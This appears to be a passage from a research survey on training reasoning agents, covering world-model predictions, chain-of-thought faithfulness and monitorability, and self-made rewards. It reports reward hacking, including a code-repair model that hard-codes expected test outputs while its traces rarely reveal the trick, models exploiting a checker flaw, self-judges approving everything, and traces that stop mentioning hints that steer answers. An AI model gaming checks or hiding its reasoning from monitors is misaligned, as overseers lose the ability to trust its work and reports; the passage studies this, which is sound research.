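Dyna-Think's first training stage copied predictions from DeepSeek-R1, including any that were wrong. The follow-up, *Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), replaces them with outcomes from the environment. To build each training trace, the method goes through three steps:

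1. A language model tries several sequences of actions from the current state in the real environment.
2. A second model estimates how promising each sequence is.
3. A third model summarises the sequences and what happened in each, then combines the summaries into one trace that compares the options and chooses a plan.

Every prediction in the resulting trace is therefore meant to be true, including those about plans the agent later rejects. An agent that only acts would never learn what those plans would have led to.

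Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 200 such episodes each from ALFWorld and a one-box version of Sokoban. Training on these episodes led to about the same success rate as training on R1's own traces in Sokoban (71.9% against 72.5%) and a much higher one in ALFWorld (78.9% against 59.4%). The new traces also used less than a tenth as many tokens.

The next stage was reinforcement learning. Standard GRPO rewarded the agent for completing the task, with a small penalty for each step. A modified version, Dyna-GRPO, also used real outcomes. In part of the training, the agent wrote a plan, the program carried it out, and the agent read the resulting states and rewrote its reasoning. The model then learned to produce the rewritten reasoning without seeing those states. The reward still depended only on the task, so the agent got no separate reward for correct predictions.

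On AndroidWorld, where agents operate a virtual phone, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% after imitation training. GRPO raised this to 35.3% and Dyna-GRPO to 40.7%. On types of task not in the training data, the model scored 15.6% after imitation, 20.3% with GRPO and 22.9% with Dyna-GRPO. Dyna-GRPO also gave the agent more information to learn from by carrying out plans and showing it the results, so more accurate predictions may not account for the method's whole advantage.

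### Does outcome reward make predictions accurate?

Both projects measured the predictions as well as task success. A language model extracted the predicted states from each trace and judged them against what happened. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Benchmark | Training | Task success | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Imitation of shortened R1 traces | 22.6% | 0.39 |
| OSWorld | Then imitation of successful runs | 23.2% | 0.47 |
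| OSWorld | Critiques, then successful runs | 26.6% | 0.56 |
| Sokoban | Imitation of traces built from search | 71.9% | 0.62 |
| Sokoban | Then GRPO | 79.1% | 0.62 |
| Sokoban | Then Dyna-GRPO instead | 82.5% | 0.67 |
| ALFWorld | Imitation of traces built from search | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| ALFWorld | Then GRPO | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| ALFWorld | Then Dyna-GRPO instead | 92.5% | 0.43 |

In the two games, GRPO raised success by seven to eight points and left the prediction scores almost unchanged. This fits the theory of value equivalence, in which an agent can choose better actions without describing their consequences any better. The imitation stage shows a similar pattern in ALFWorld, where training on traces built from search led to almost 20 points more success than training on R1's traces, but raised the prediction score only to 0.37, compared with 0.34 for R1's. True predictions in the training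 data evidently helped the agent without making its own predictions much more accurate.

On OSWorld, by contrast, training on successful runs, which also selects by outcome, raised the prediction score from 0.39 to 0.47 while success barely changed. One possible reason is that imitation copies the whole text of a successful run, including its predictions, which may be right more often than those in failed runs. The scores also cover only the actions each agent chose, so an agent could improve its score by taking more predictable actions.

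Outcome reward alone therefore doesn't reliably produce accurate written predictions. In all three environments, scores were highest when training also used the real next state. But the extra gain in the games was only about 0.05, and the evidence comes from two small text games and one set of desktop tasks. The judges were also language models, and GPT-4o judged the OSWorld predictions after writing the critiques used in training, so part of the gain there may reflect its own biases. Still, checking a prediction against the next screen is easier than assessing a step in a proof.

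Within each environment, agents tended to succeed more often on tasks where they predicted well. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.45 on OSWorld and generally higher in the games. This doesn't establish that good predictions caused success, since some tasks may be easier both to predict and to complete. In ALFWorld, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.48 after GRPO, which suggests that success came to depend less on accurate predictions.

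Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking by Doing*, are more optimistic about outcome reward. They never reward a prediction. Their agent acts over several turns, sees the results, and receives

reward = outcome × (actions that changed the state / all actions)

A successful run in which 15 of 20 moves changed something earns 0.75 of the full reward. As training continues, the program lowers the turn limit, so the agent has to plan more moves before it sees what they do.

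In the final test, where the agent had to write its whole plan at once, it solved 78.6% of Sokoban levels, compared with 49.1% for a model that had always trained on whole plans. On larger maps, the agent solved 52.7% and the other model 2.3%. Shu and colleagues conclude that the agent had internalised how the environment works, but their main evidence is its success on the task, and an agent could also succeed with partly false descriptions of what its moves do. The same training did not have this effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they attribute the difference to that model's lack of habits such as reflection and self-correction.

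### Choosing how far to look ahead

In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a separate world model for prediction, as Thinker does. They trained this model, a language model, on next states from expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, then froze it, so reward can't change its predictions. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the resulting state, and the two alternate for K steps. The agent reads this imagined sequence before choosing its real action.

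A small layer added to the policy chooses K before each action. The demonstrations don't show how far an expert looked ahead, so Liu and colleagues label each expert action with the K that gives the highest value of

log p(expert action | state, K imagined steps) − λK

where λ is the price of an imagined step. Suppose λ = 0.1, and the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.30 without imagination, 0.40 after one step, 0.50 after two and 0.52 after three. The values are −1.20, −1.02, −0.89 and −0.95, so the label is 2. The imagined steps follow the expert's own actions, so they may give away the action that the policy has to predict, and the labels may then overstate the benefit of looking ahead. Reinforcement learning on the real task, with the same kind of price per imagined step, then adjusts both K and the policy.

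With Qwen3-8B, the trained Imagine-then-Plan agent solved 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.7% for plain imitation of the experts and 82.1% for imitation combined with training on next states. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it led the combined method by only 57.0% to 54.3%. Both baselines learned by imitation, and without its reinforcement learning stage Imagine-then-Plan solved only 71.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Much of its lead may therefore come from reinforcement learning, or from using reinforcement learning and imagination together, rather than from imagination alone.

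When the policy was only prompted, with no change to its weights, imagined steps raised its success on ALFWorld from 19.3% to 41.4%. This is a cleaner comparison, but the world model had been trained on ALFWorld, so the imagined steps could have given the policy information from that training.

When Liu and colleagues fixed the lookahead K for every action, success rose up to a moderate K and then fell, while token use kept growing. The world model's errors accumulated with each step, and success on ALFWorld peaked at K = 3. An agent that chose K for itself succeeded more often than agents with any fixed K, and used far fewer tokens than those with a long fixed lookahead. It also beat agents that picked K at random, so varying K was not enough to explain its advantage. It looked further ahead in ScienceWorld, where tasks take more steps.

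### Scoring the written model of a physics problem

In a physics exercise, no later observation shows whether the solver understood the situation. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which a ball moves along a horizontal rail from A to B and then down an arc into an electric field. A model wrongly wrote that A and B were at different heights, and derived a negative value for the square of the ball's speed. It then set the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, without rechecking the heights.

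Yang and colleagues train a model to write down its picture of the problem before solving it. This covers the objects, the constraints, the governing equations and a plan. The total reward has three parts:

R = 0.4 · R_M + 0.4 · R_S + 0.2 · R_A

For R_M, GPT-4o-mini extracts claims, such as which law applies to which quantities, from the written set-up and from a reference version, and a formula measures how well the two sets of claims match. For R_S, the model writes its solution as pseudocode, another model translates this into a program, and automatic tests check, for example, whether energy is conserved. R_A is the usual reward for a correct answer.

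A solution that scores 0.9 for its set-up and passes 80% of the tests but gets the answer wrong earns a reward of 0.68. One that scores 0.2, passes 30% of the tests and reaches the right answer by luck earns 0.40. Under outcome reward alone, only the second would earn anything.

On PhysReason, a benchmark of physics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 32.8% after training on the answer reward alone. The score was 44.0% with the set-up reward added, 45.3% with the solution tests added instead, and 47.9% with both. Rewarding an accurate set-up therefore led to more correct answers, but these scores don't measure how accurate the set-ups became.

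Some of the gain may come from extra supervision. The main comparison also changed the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Without that imitation stage, the full reward gave 37.3%, compared with 31.4% for a reward from a language model that judged each response using the reference solution. The solution tests also reduced the share of GRPO groups with identical rewards, which provide no learning signal, from about 30% under the answer reward alone to about 9%.

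The test set has only 120 problems, and the tests have gaps, for instance when an error occurs in the final simplification. This kind of process reward also needs a reference solution for every training problem, whereas an agent on a computer can check its prediction by clicking.

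## Training runs that track whether reasoning stays informative

A researcher can check a written prediction against the next screen, but no later event shows whether a reasoning trace mentions what decided the answer. Researchers therefore introduce something that influences the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the trace mentions it, or they alter the trace and check whether the answer changes. They can repeat these tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to track whether traces become more or less informative as the answers improve.

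### How researchers test a trace

The most common test is to plant a hint, which a faithful trace should mention if the hint decided the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) used hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In multiple-choice questions, the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, leaked grading code, or an answer the model had supposedly obtained by breaking into a system.

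This test covers only influences that the researchers thought to plant, and only questions on which the hint worked. If training makes a model better at resisting hints, later checkpoints are scored on fewer and probably harder questions. The scores also depend on how mentions of the hint are detected. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches the response for certain words, which could count a passing mention as an admission.

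Another test cuts the trace short and makes the model answer immediately, or inserts a mistake and lets the model continue. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model probably didn't need the rest of the trace. But an easy problem may need very little reasoning, and a trace the model didn't need may still accurately describe how it found the answer.

Cutting a trace also disturbs its format. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Cutting the trace changed many decisions, but replacing the cut part with filler of the same length changed even more. Without its usual reasoning, the model almost always chose to speak, whatever the conversation was about. Comparing the cut trace with the filler isolates the effect of the content, which was modest but reliable.

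A third measure is a version of Guan and colleagues' monitoring score, the product of a monitor's sensitivity to true cases and its specificity in leaving innocent ones alone. In the runs by Xiong and colleagues, the monitor is another language model that reads each trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. A model sometimes gives the hinted answer without any hint, so they correct for this. If p₀ is how often the model gives that answer without the hint and p₁ how often it does so with the hint, the hint explains a share R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the hinted answers. The score for a question is

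min(f / R, 1) · √(c₀ · c₁)

where f is the share of hint-following traces that the monitor flags. The monitor correctly leaves alone a share c₀ of the traces written without the hint, and a share c₁ of those in which the model saw the hint but answered differently. Suppose p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.8, so R = 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the hint-following traces, its corrected sensitivity is 0.8. With c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0.81, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

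The researchers tell the monitor what the hint was, so the score measures whether a reader who already suspected the model of using the hint could confirm it, not whether a reader would suspect it in the first place. The score also can't show that the trace affected the answer, because a model that always mentions the hints it follows would score well even if it had settled on the answer before writing anything.

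Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried measures that don't require a hint. One of them blocks the answer's access to the trace and records how much the answer probabilities change. A more faithful model should show a larger change, but Qwen3-8B showed a smaller one than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, even though it acknowledged the hint more often (in 89.4% of the cases where a hint changed its answer, compared with 54.3%). Another measure, of how strongly small changes to the trace's tokens would affect the answer, ranked the two models correctly. This is reassuring, but it is limited evidence because only two models were compared.

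### Early gains under outcome reward

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early result of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Ordinary outcome training made traces more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. Xiong and colleagues call such gains a "free gift" because nobody rewarded the model for faithful traces, and they set out to find when these gains appear.

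They trained two small models that could already write long traces, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for 800 steps of GRPO. The reward was for correct answers, with a small addition for the right format. Separate runs used 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 programming problems, 3,600 science questions, or 5,000 instruction-following tasks, in which a program checks whether the response obeys the stated constraints. The table shows the gains in monitoring score, averaged over both models and over tests in science, programming, medicine and general facts:

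| Training data | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| All four | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Part of the contrast between the columns may come from how they are defined. The early column uses the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and the late column starts from that peak. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the early gain and shrinks the late one, much like the optimizer's curse. But the early gain is larger in every row, often by a wide margin.

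Instruction-following data helped most, mainly when combined with other data. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.542 when trained on the other three kinds of data and 0.633 when trained on all four. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's peaks were 0.420 and 0.500. Training for 600 steps on the other three kinds and then 600 steps on instruction following gave higher scores, 0.639 and 0.566, although these runs were also longer. When trained only on instruction following, the smaller model reached just 0.388 and became substantially worse at other tasks.

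Xiong and colleagues suspect that practice in meeting explicit constraints makes the reasoning and the output more consistent with each other. A less encouraging possibility is that the model learns to take account of everything in the prompt, including hints. It may then mention hints more often without reporting other influences any better.

Better reasoning in general did not explain the gains in monitoring scores. Accuracy and monitoring scores rose together in some domains but moved in opposite directions in others, and the pattern differed between the two models. Training Qwen3-4B on science questions lowered its monitoring score slightly on science and considerably on programming.

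### What changed inside the models

To explain the gains, Xiong and colleagues compared the scores with each checkpoint's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Checkpoints with lower entropy usually had higher scores. On medical questions, the correlation for the smaller model was about −0.82. Training may have narrowed the model's output to a few patterns of reasoning that a monitor can easily read. But entropy tends to fall during this kind of training anyway, and two quantities that both change over time will correlate even if neither affects the other.

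They also measured where the models directed their attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. When scores were higher, both the trace and the answer attended more to the prompt, and the answer attended less to the trace. So the models don't seem to have become easier to monitor by relying more on their reasoning.

Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses. Xiong and colleagues got a better result from a more direct test, in which they changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the final answer changed with it. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher monitoring scores also tended to follow the altered trace on most tasks. For the smaller model, this held in mathematics but varied elsewhere. The test covers only the step from the trace's conclusion to the final answer, and a model can copy that conclusion without having used the steps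 that led to it.

Two further comparisons used the smaller model on mathematics. Raising the limit on response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average monitoring score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy rose slightly. Training on hard problems, those with at most 8 correct answers in 16 attempts, gave a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. The model also learned much less from the hard problems, so the score may be low because little changed during that run.

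Scores were also lower on harder test questions. This may not contradict the argument that a hard problem forces the trace to carry real information, because that argument applies only when the model solves the problem. A model that can't solve it may copy the hint instead, which requires no written steps however hard the question is.

### Runs in which answers and traces came apart

Jia and colleagues got a worse result in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition problems without any hints, then tested its checkpoints with wrong hints. As ordinary outcome training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed.

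Models that reason about images show a similar decline. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls a response faithful if its final answer agrees with the conclusion of its trace. With more reinforcement learning, accuracy on visual questions rose, but answers and traces disagreed more often. Adding misleading captions to the training data made the models more robust but did not stop the disagreement from growing. Rewarding agreement restored faithfulness, but combining that reward with the misleading captions made training unstable.

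Disagreement of this kind is easier to interpret than a missing hint, because the answer in the trace differs from the one the model gives. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a trace that rationalises an answer chosen in advance would also match the final answer.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, separated how useful a trace is from how much the model depends on it, which most of these tests mix together. Their models look at a picture, describe its quality in a trace and then give a score. The table shows how closely the scores followed human viewers' rankings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The trained models were rewarded for scores close to the human ones.

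| Model | Own trace | Trace about another picture | Filler | Trace from the model before or after training, same picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The last column shows that training produced better traces. When the untrained 7B model read the trained model's trace, its agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.60 to 0.88. But the trained 7B model hardly needed a good trace, since it scored almost as well with the untrained model's traces and lost little even when the trace described a different picture. The larger model still depended considerably on its trace.

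The filler results complicate this, because even the untrained models did no worse with filler than with their own traces. Evidently, a misleading trace could change their answers, even though they answered just as well without a true one. Swapping in a misleading trace therefore tests whether a trace's content can influence the answer, while replacing the trace with filler tests whether the answer depends on that content. The trained 7B model partly fits the vestigial-reasoning hypothesis, in which a trace remains after the answer has stopped depending on it, but its trace became more informative in the process.

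### Making the answer depend on the trace

Instead of hoping that reward will preserve the connection, one can remove the model's other sources of information. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, train a model to write a trace from which a second, frozen copy has to predict the answer without seeing the question. In its general form, the reward is

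ln P(answer | trained model's trace) − ln P(answer | untrained model's trace)

This has the same form as RLP's reward for predicting a document's next token, but it compares the trace with an untrained model's trace instead of with no trace. "Markovian" describes processes whose future depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.

This training raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 24.6% to 35.7%. On a separate task of adding fifteen numbers, the predictions became more sensitive to changed digits, random characters and missing endings in the reasoning as training went on. Llama 2 also predicted the answers better from the trained traces, so the information in them was not in a form that only Mistral could use.

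The design guarantees that the answer is predicted from the trace, but the trace may not show how the model worked it out. The model that writes the trace still sees the question, so it could compute the answer within its layers and then write it down. In the addition task, up to 90% of the traces contained the answer. From early in training, cutting just the last 10% of the trace hurt the predictions, which suggests that the frozen copy relied heavily on the last few tokens. Viteri and colleagues point out that their argument requires answers longer than the trace, so that the trace can't contain them.

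Jia and colleagues change only how the model learns, leaving its access to the question intact. In their most consistent method, only token positions in the reasoning trace contribute directly to the weight update, while sampling and reward stay the same. On competition mathematics, a model trained this way was as accurate as one trained ordinarily and followed wrong hints just as often, but it did not become less likely to mention the hints.

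Jia and colleagues also trained a model to repair code, rewarding it for passing visible tests. It soon passed nearly all of them, often by writing a table of the expected outputs, but only about 32% of hidden tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning traces almost never revealed this trick. The model kept cheating under three of the four methods they tried, but its traces revealed the trick much more often, which would have given a monitor evidence of the cheating.

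### Rewards for faithful traces

Sivakumaran and colleagues reward a model for reasoning traces that other models can follow. They cut each trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three "listener" models continue from each cut. The original model earns a point, up to a total of nine, each time a listener reaches the same answer it did, even if that answer is wrong. Their full method, REMUL, adds a separate stage of training on correct answers, in which the loss excludes the trace.

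The averages below, for Qwen3-14B on four reasoning benchmarks, follow from the published scores:

| Training | Accuracy | Changed answers that the model attributed to the hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% |
| Mentions of hints | 46.4% | 78.4% |

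Combining the two rewards gave worse results on both measures than no training, and using separate stages avoided most of the conflict. The gains from REMUL are small, especially since the only questions that count are those where the hint changed the answer. A model could also get its listeners to agree with it by stating its answer in the first few lines. Tests with shortened traces are evidence against this, because after training the model generally needed more of its trace to answer correctly.

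Step-level rewards give a more detailed signal, but they may reward a different property. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as faithful if the passage the model is reading supports it. When the final answer is right, the program rewards each supported sentence and penalizes each unsupported one. It also restarts the trace from just before the first unsupported sentence, so that training can compare the two continuations directly.

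With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on five sets of reading questions from 44.9 to 62.3, while an outcome-only version of GRPO lowered it to 38.7. Nie and colleagues also report that outcome reward alone made unsupported statements in the traces more common, so their method should give readers fewer false statements. But every sentence in a trace can have support in the passage and still play no part in producing the answer, so such support is closer to trace validity than to faithfulness as the term applies to hints.

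Mendi and Bent tried to reward a model directly for depending on its reasoning trace. The model earned a reward of 1 for a correct decision about whether to speak, and 1.3 if that decision also differed from the one it made after a shortened trace. Training with this reward did not measurably improve the decisions or increase the trace's influence on them. Even the specific kind of dependence that earned the bonus did not increase.

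One explanation they offer is that the bonus measured the wrong thing. Cutting the trace disturbs its format, so a policy could earn the bonus by relying on the presence of a trace, regardless of its content. Since the model tends to speak when its trace is cut, a correct decision to stay silent would often have earned the bonus automatically. The training signal was also weak. In the original set-up, about 15 of every 16 groups of sampled responses had identical rewards within the group and so provided no signal. A run with more varied samples fixed most of this problem but did not improve the decisions, so the weak signal is unlikely to fully explain the poor results.

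Rewarding or penalising a reasoning trace for its wording can make it less informative, because the model may learn to produce whatever wording scores well.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "faithful". Xiong and colleagues found that models acknowledged hints more clearly, Zhao and colleagues found that answers matched traces less often, and Li and colleagues found that a model relied less on traces that had become more useful. These are different properties, so all three findings could be true of one model.

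The hint results of Jia and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the early gains, because both groups tested whether traces acknowledge wrong hints. However, the models that improved had already learned to write long traces when measurement began, while Jia and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The results conflict mostly in the early phase, since mathematics training also lowered the monitoring score after step 300 in the study that found early gains.

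The task probably matters more than the name of the method. Judging a picture takes little step-by-step computation, so a network can learn a shortcut from the image straight to the score. A long calculation leaves less room for this. Size may matter too, since the 32-billion-parameter image model kept more of its dependence on the trace than the 7-billion-parameter one. But two sizes compared on one task are too little evidence to extend the trend to frontier models, for which developers report their own measurements.

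Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. When Mendi and Bent repeated one training run with three random seeds, the results varied more between seeds than between the rewards they were comparing. A late decline of 0.04 could easily disappear in a second run.

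## Experiments in which reasoning models rely on their own checks

Reasoning models often stop partway through a trace to write something like "wait, let me check that". This is a self-check, a model's own judgement of whether its reasoning or answer is correct. Developers use self-checks in three ways: as a step in the trace, while something outside the model grades the final answer; as a filter on finished answers; or as the reward in training.

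In the first case, the model loses reward when it approves a wrong answer. A filter or a self-made reward instead favours any answer that passes the check, including wrong ones.

### Checks inside the trace

Under outcome reward, a check is a thought action like any other, and training reinforces it if it raises the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model's draft answer is right with probability p, and checking repairs a share c of wrong drafts but spoils a share b of right ones. The check then changes accuracy by

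(1 − p) · c − p · b

If c = 0.3 and b = 0.05, a model gains 9 percentage points when 60% of its drafts are right, but loses about 3 when 95% are right. The same habit can therefore help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

Measuring c and b requires comparing the answer the model would have given before the check with the one it gives afterwards. Counting how often it writes "wait" measures neither. Meta's experiment with resets offers some indirect evidence that models can find their own mistakes. But the traces in that experiment were already known to have failed, whereas a model checking its own work also has to detect that something is wrong.

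As with other false steps, outside reward discourages a bad check only if the check leads the model to give fewer correct answers. Approving every draft doesn't reduce a model's reward on problems where it couldn't have fixed the mistake anyway.

### What a filter can achieve

Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are right, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the check accepts 18 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so only 43% of the accepted answers are right. If the problems are harder and only 5% of attempts are right, the check accepts 4.5 right answers and 28.5 wrong ones, and the share falls to 14%. The share falls because the model produces more wrong answers, even though the check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before.

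These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that grade answers. In one of those studies, a language model grading answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

Retrying until the check accepts an answer doesn't raise the 43%, since each new attempt has the same odds. On a problem the model can't solve, a check that accepts each wrong answer with probability 0.3 will accept at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time.

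Checking the same answer twice can help only if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two independent checks would both accept 81% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones, and 69% of the answers that passed both would be right. If the check instead accepts the same 30% of wrong answers every time, the second check removes none of them. It may also reject some right answers by chance, which would lower the share of accepted answers that are right from 43% after one check to 40% after two.

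A model is likely to repeat its mistakes when it checks itself. If it misreads a question while solving it, it may misread it the same way while checking. Suppose it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose also that the check accepts the right answer 90% of the time, always accepts that wrong answer, and rejects all other wrong answers. Then only 23% of the accepted answers are right, however often the model retries.

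Filters can also get worse as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without access to the correct answer rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If the strong model is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers, filtering raises the share of right answers only from 60% to 62%.

### The same check as a reward

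A check that makes a poor filter may still make a useful reward. If ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers it rejects, the average reward is

E[reward] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves a difference of 0.6 in favour of right answers. If the errors are random, training moves in the right direction with 60% of the strength it would have with a perfect check.

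This no longer holds if the model can learn to cause the errors. In one controlled experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". After training, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker didn't have this flaw. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on their frequency than on whether the model can find and reproduce them.

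### Majority vote

In the most widely studied kind of self-made reward, the model answers each question several times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every output that gives it. The model does not have to judge its answers explicitly.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what this does to a single question. If p is the current probability of the majority answer, one round of training can raise it at most to

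p′ = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β). If every round triples the odds, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, 86% and then 95%. He and colleagues prove that its probability approaches 1, whether or not it is correct, as long as it stays the majority answer and every update makes it more likely.

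They observed much the same with a related reward for confident outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer even more likely, whether it was right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

On about 17,000 problems, majority-vote training at first matched or outperformed training with the true answers. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run, the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. tuned the settings for five kinds of self-made reward, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

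Rewards based on a majority vote can be mostly correct at the start of training even when many of the majority answers are wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model answers a hard question 16 times. Three outputs share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other twelve give twelve different wrong answers. The three outputs are wrongly rewarded and the right one wrongly gets nothing, but the other twelve correctly get nothing, so 75% of the rewards are correct. If training then leads all 16 outputs to the shared answer, the total reward rises, but every reward is wrong because the scattered wrong answers that had correctly gone unrewarded are gone.

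Average accuracy can miss some of the damage. In another study from the survey, three models trained on their own majority votes lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and became able to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't before, while their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had stopped solving those they had solved only occasionally.

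### Rewards for confidence

A self-certainty reward measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the output. It relies on the model being more confident when it is right. Unlike voting, it doesn't need final answers to compare, so it could in principle apply to any text.

Such rewards fail in different ways depending on their formula. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens favours very short outputs, because each extra token lowers the product. Averaging the model's uncertainty over the tokens favours repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. In the comparison by He and colleagues, self-certainty and majority vote got worse more slowly than the other three rewards.

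Self-certainty has done worse in longer runs. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried. The settings covered Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems.

### A model that judges itself

The most direct approach is to ask the model whether its answer is good. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Soft-SVeRL* for instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". A separate model turned each instruction into a checklist, and the original model assessed its response against each item, so a response that met two of the three requirements could earn partial credit.

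The trained model was Command R7B, and the final test was IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions:

| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate model with 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.2% |
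| A separate model with 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0% |
| Exact rules | 500 | 88.9% |

When the same weights both wrote and judged the responses, the model could earn more reward by writing better responses or by approving more of them. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly every item whether or not the response satisfies it. All responses then earn about the same reward, regardless of quality.

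The fixed copy had the same blind spots as the initial model, and training with it led to neither improvement nor collapse. This suggests that shared blind spots can make a judge useless, but that the large drop came from the judge changing during training. The run with the fixed copy was only half as long, however, so performance might have declined later.

The safeguards included taking several votes per checklist item and penalizing the judge for approving items in responses that had failed overall. The judge was also trained on examples with known verdicts and on the model's own recent responses where the judge's votes largely agreed. When the penalty was too strong, the score reached only 74.8%, and weakening it gave 75.6%. Adding the recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%. The gain over the starting score is small compared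 with the gain from a larger, separate judge. The runs stopped after 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would have prevented collapse by step 400.

Self-judging worked better on Countdown, a task where checking is much easier than solving. The model has to search for a way to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can check an expression with arithmetic alone. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit the judge, then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising.

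An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% accuracy and ended above 80%. It learned with either of two judging prompts, while the base version learned with only one. So a developer needs to know that a model can check answers before relying on it to judge its own, and Countdown is about the most favourable task for self-judging.

### Models that were already strong

Training on majority vote mostly helps models that already know the subject. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, only models with extra pretraining on mathematics improved, in both mathematics and science. A general Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps as its outputs converged on a single answer.

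They also asked a language model whether each trace supported its answer. They call this faithfulness, but it is closer to trace validity. In mathematics, Llama models learned their training questions faster than Qwen models and produced more varied outputs, but their correct answers more often followed reasoning that didn't support them. The Llama models also improved less on new problems.

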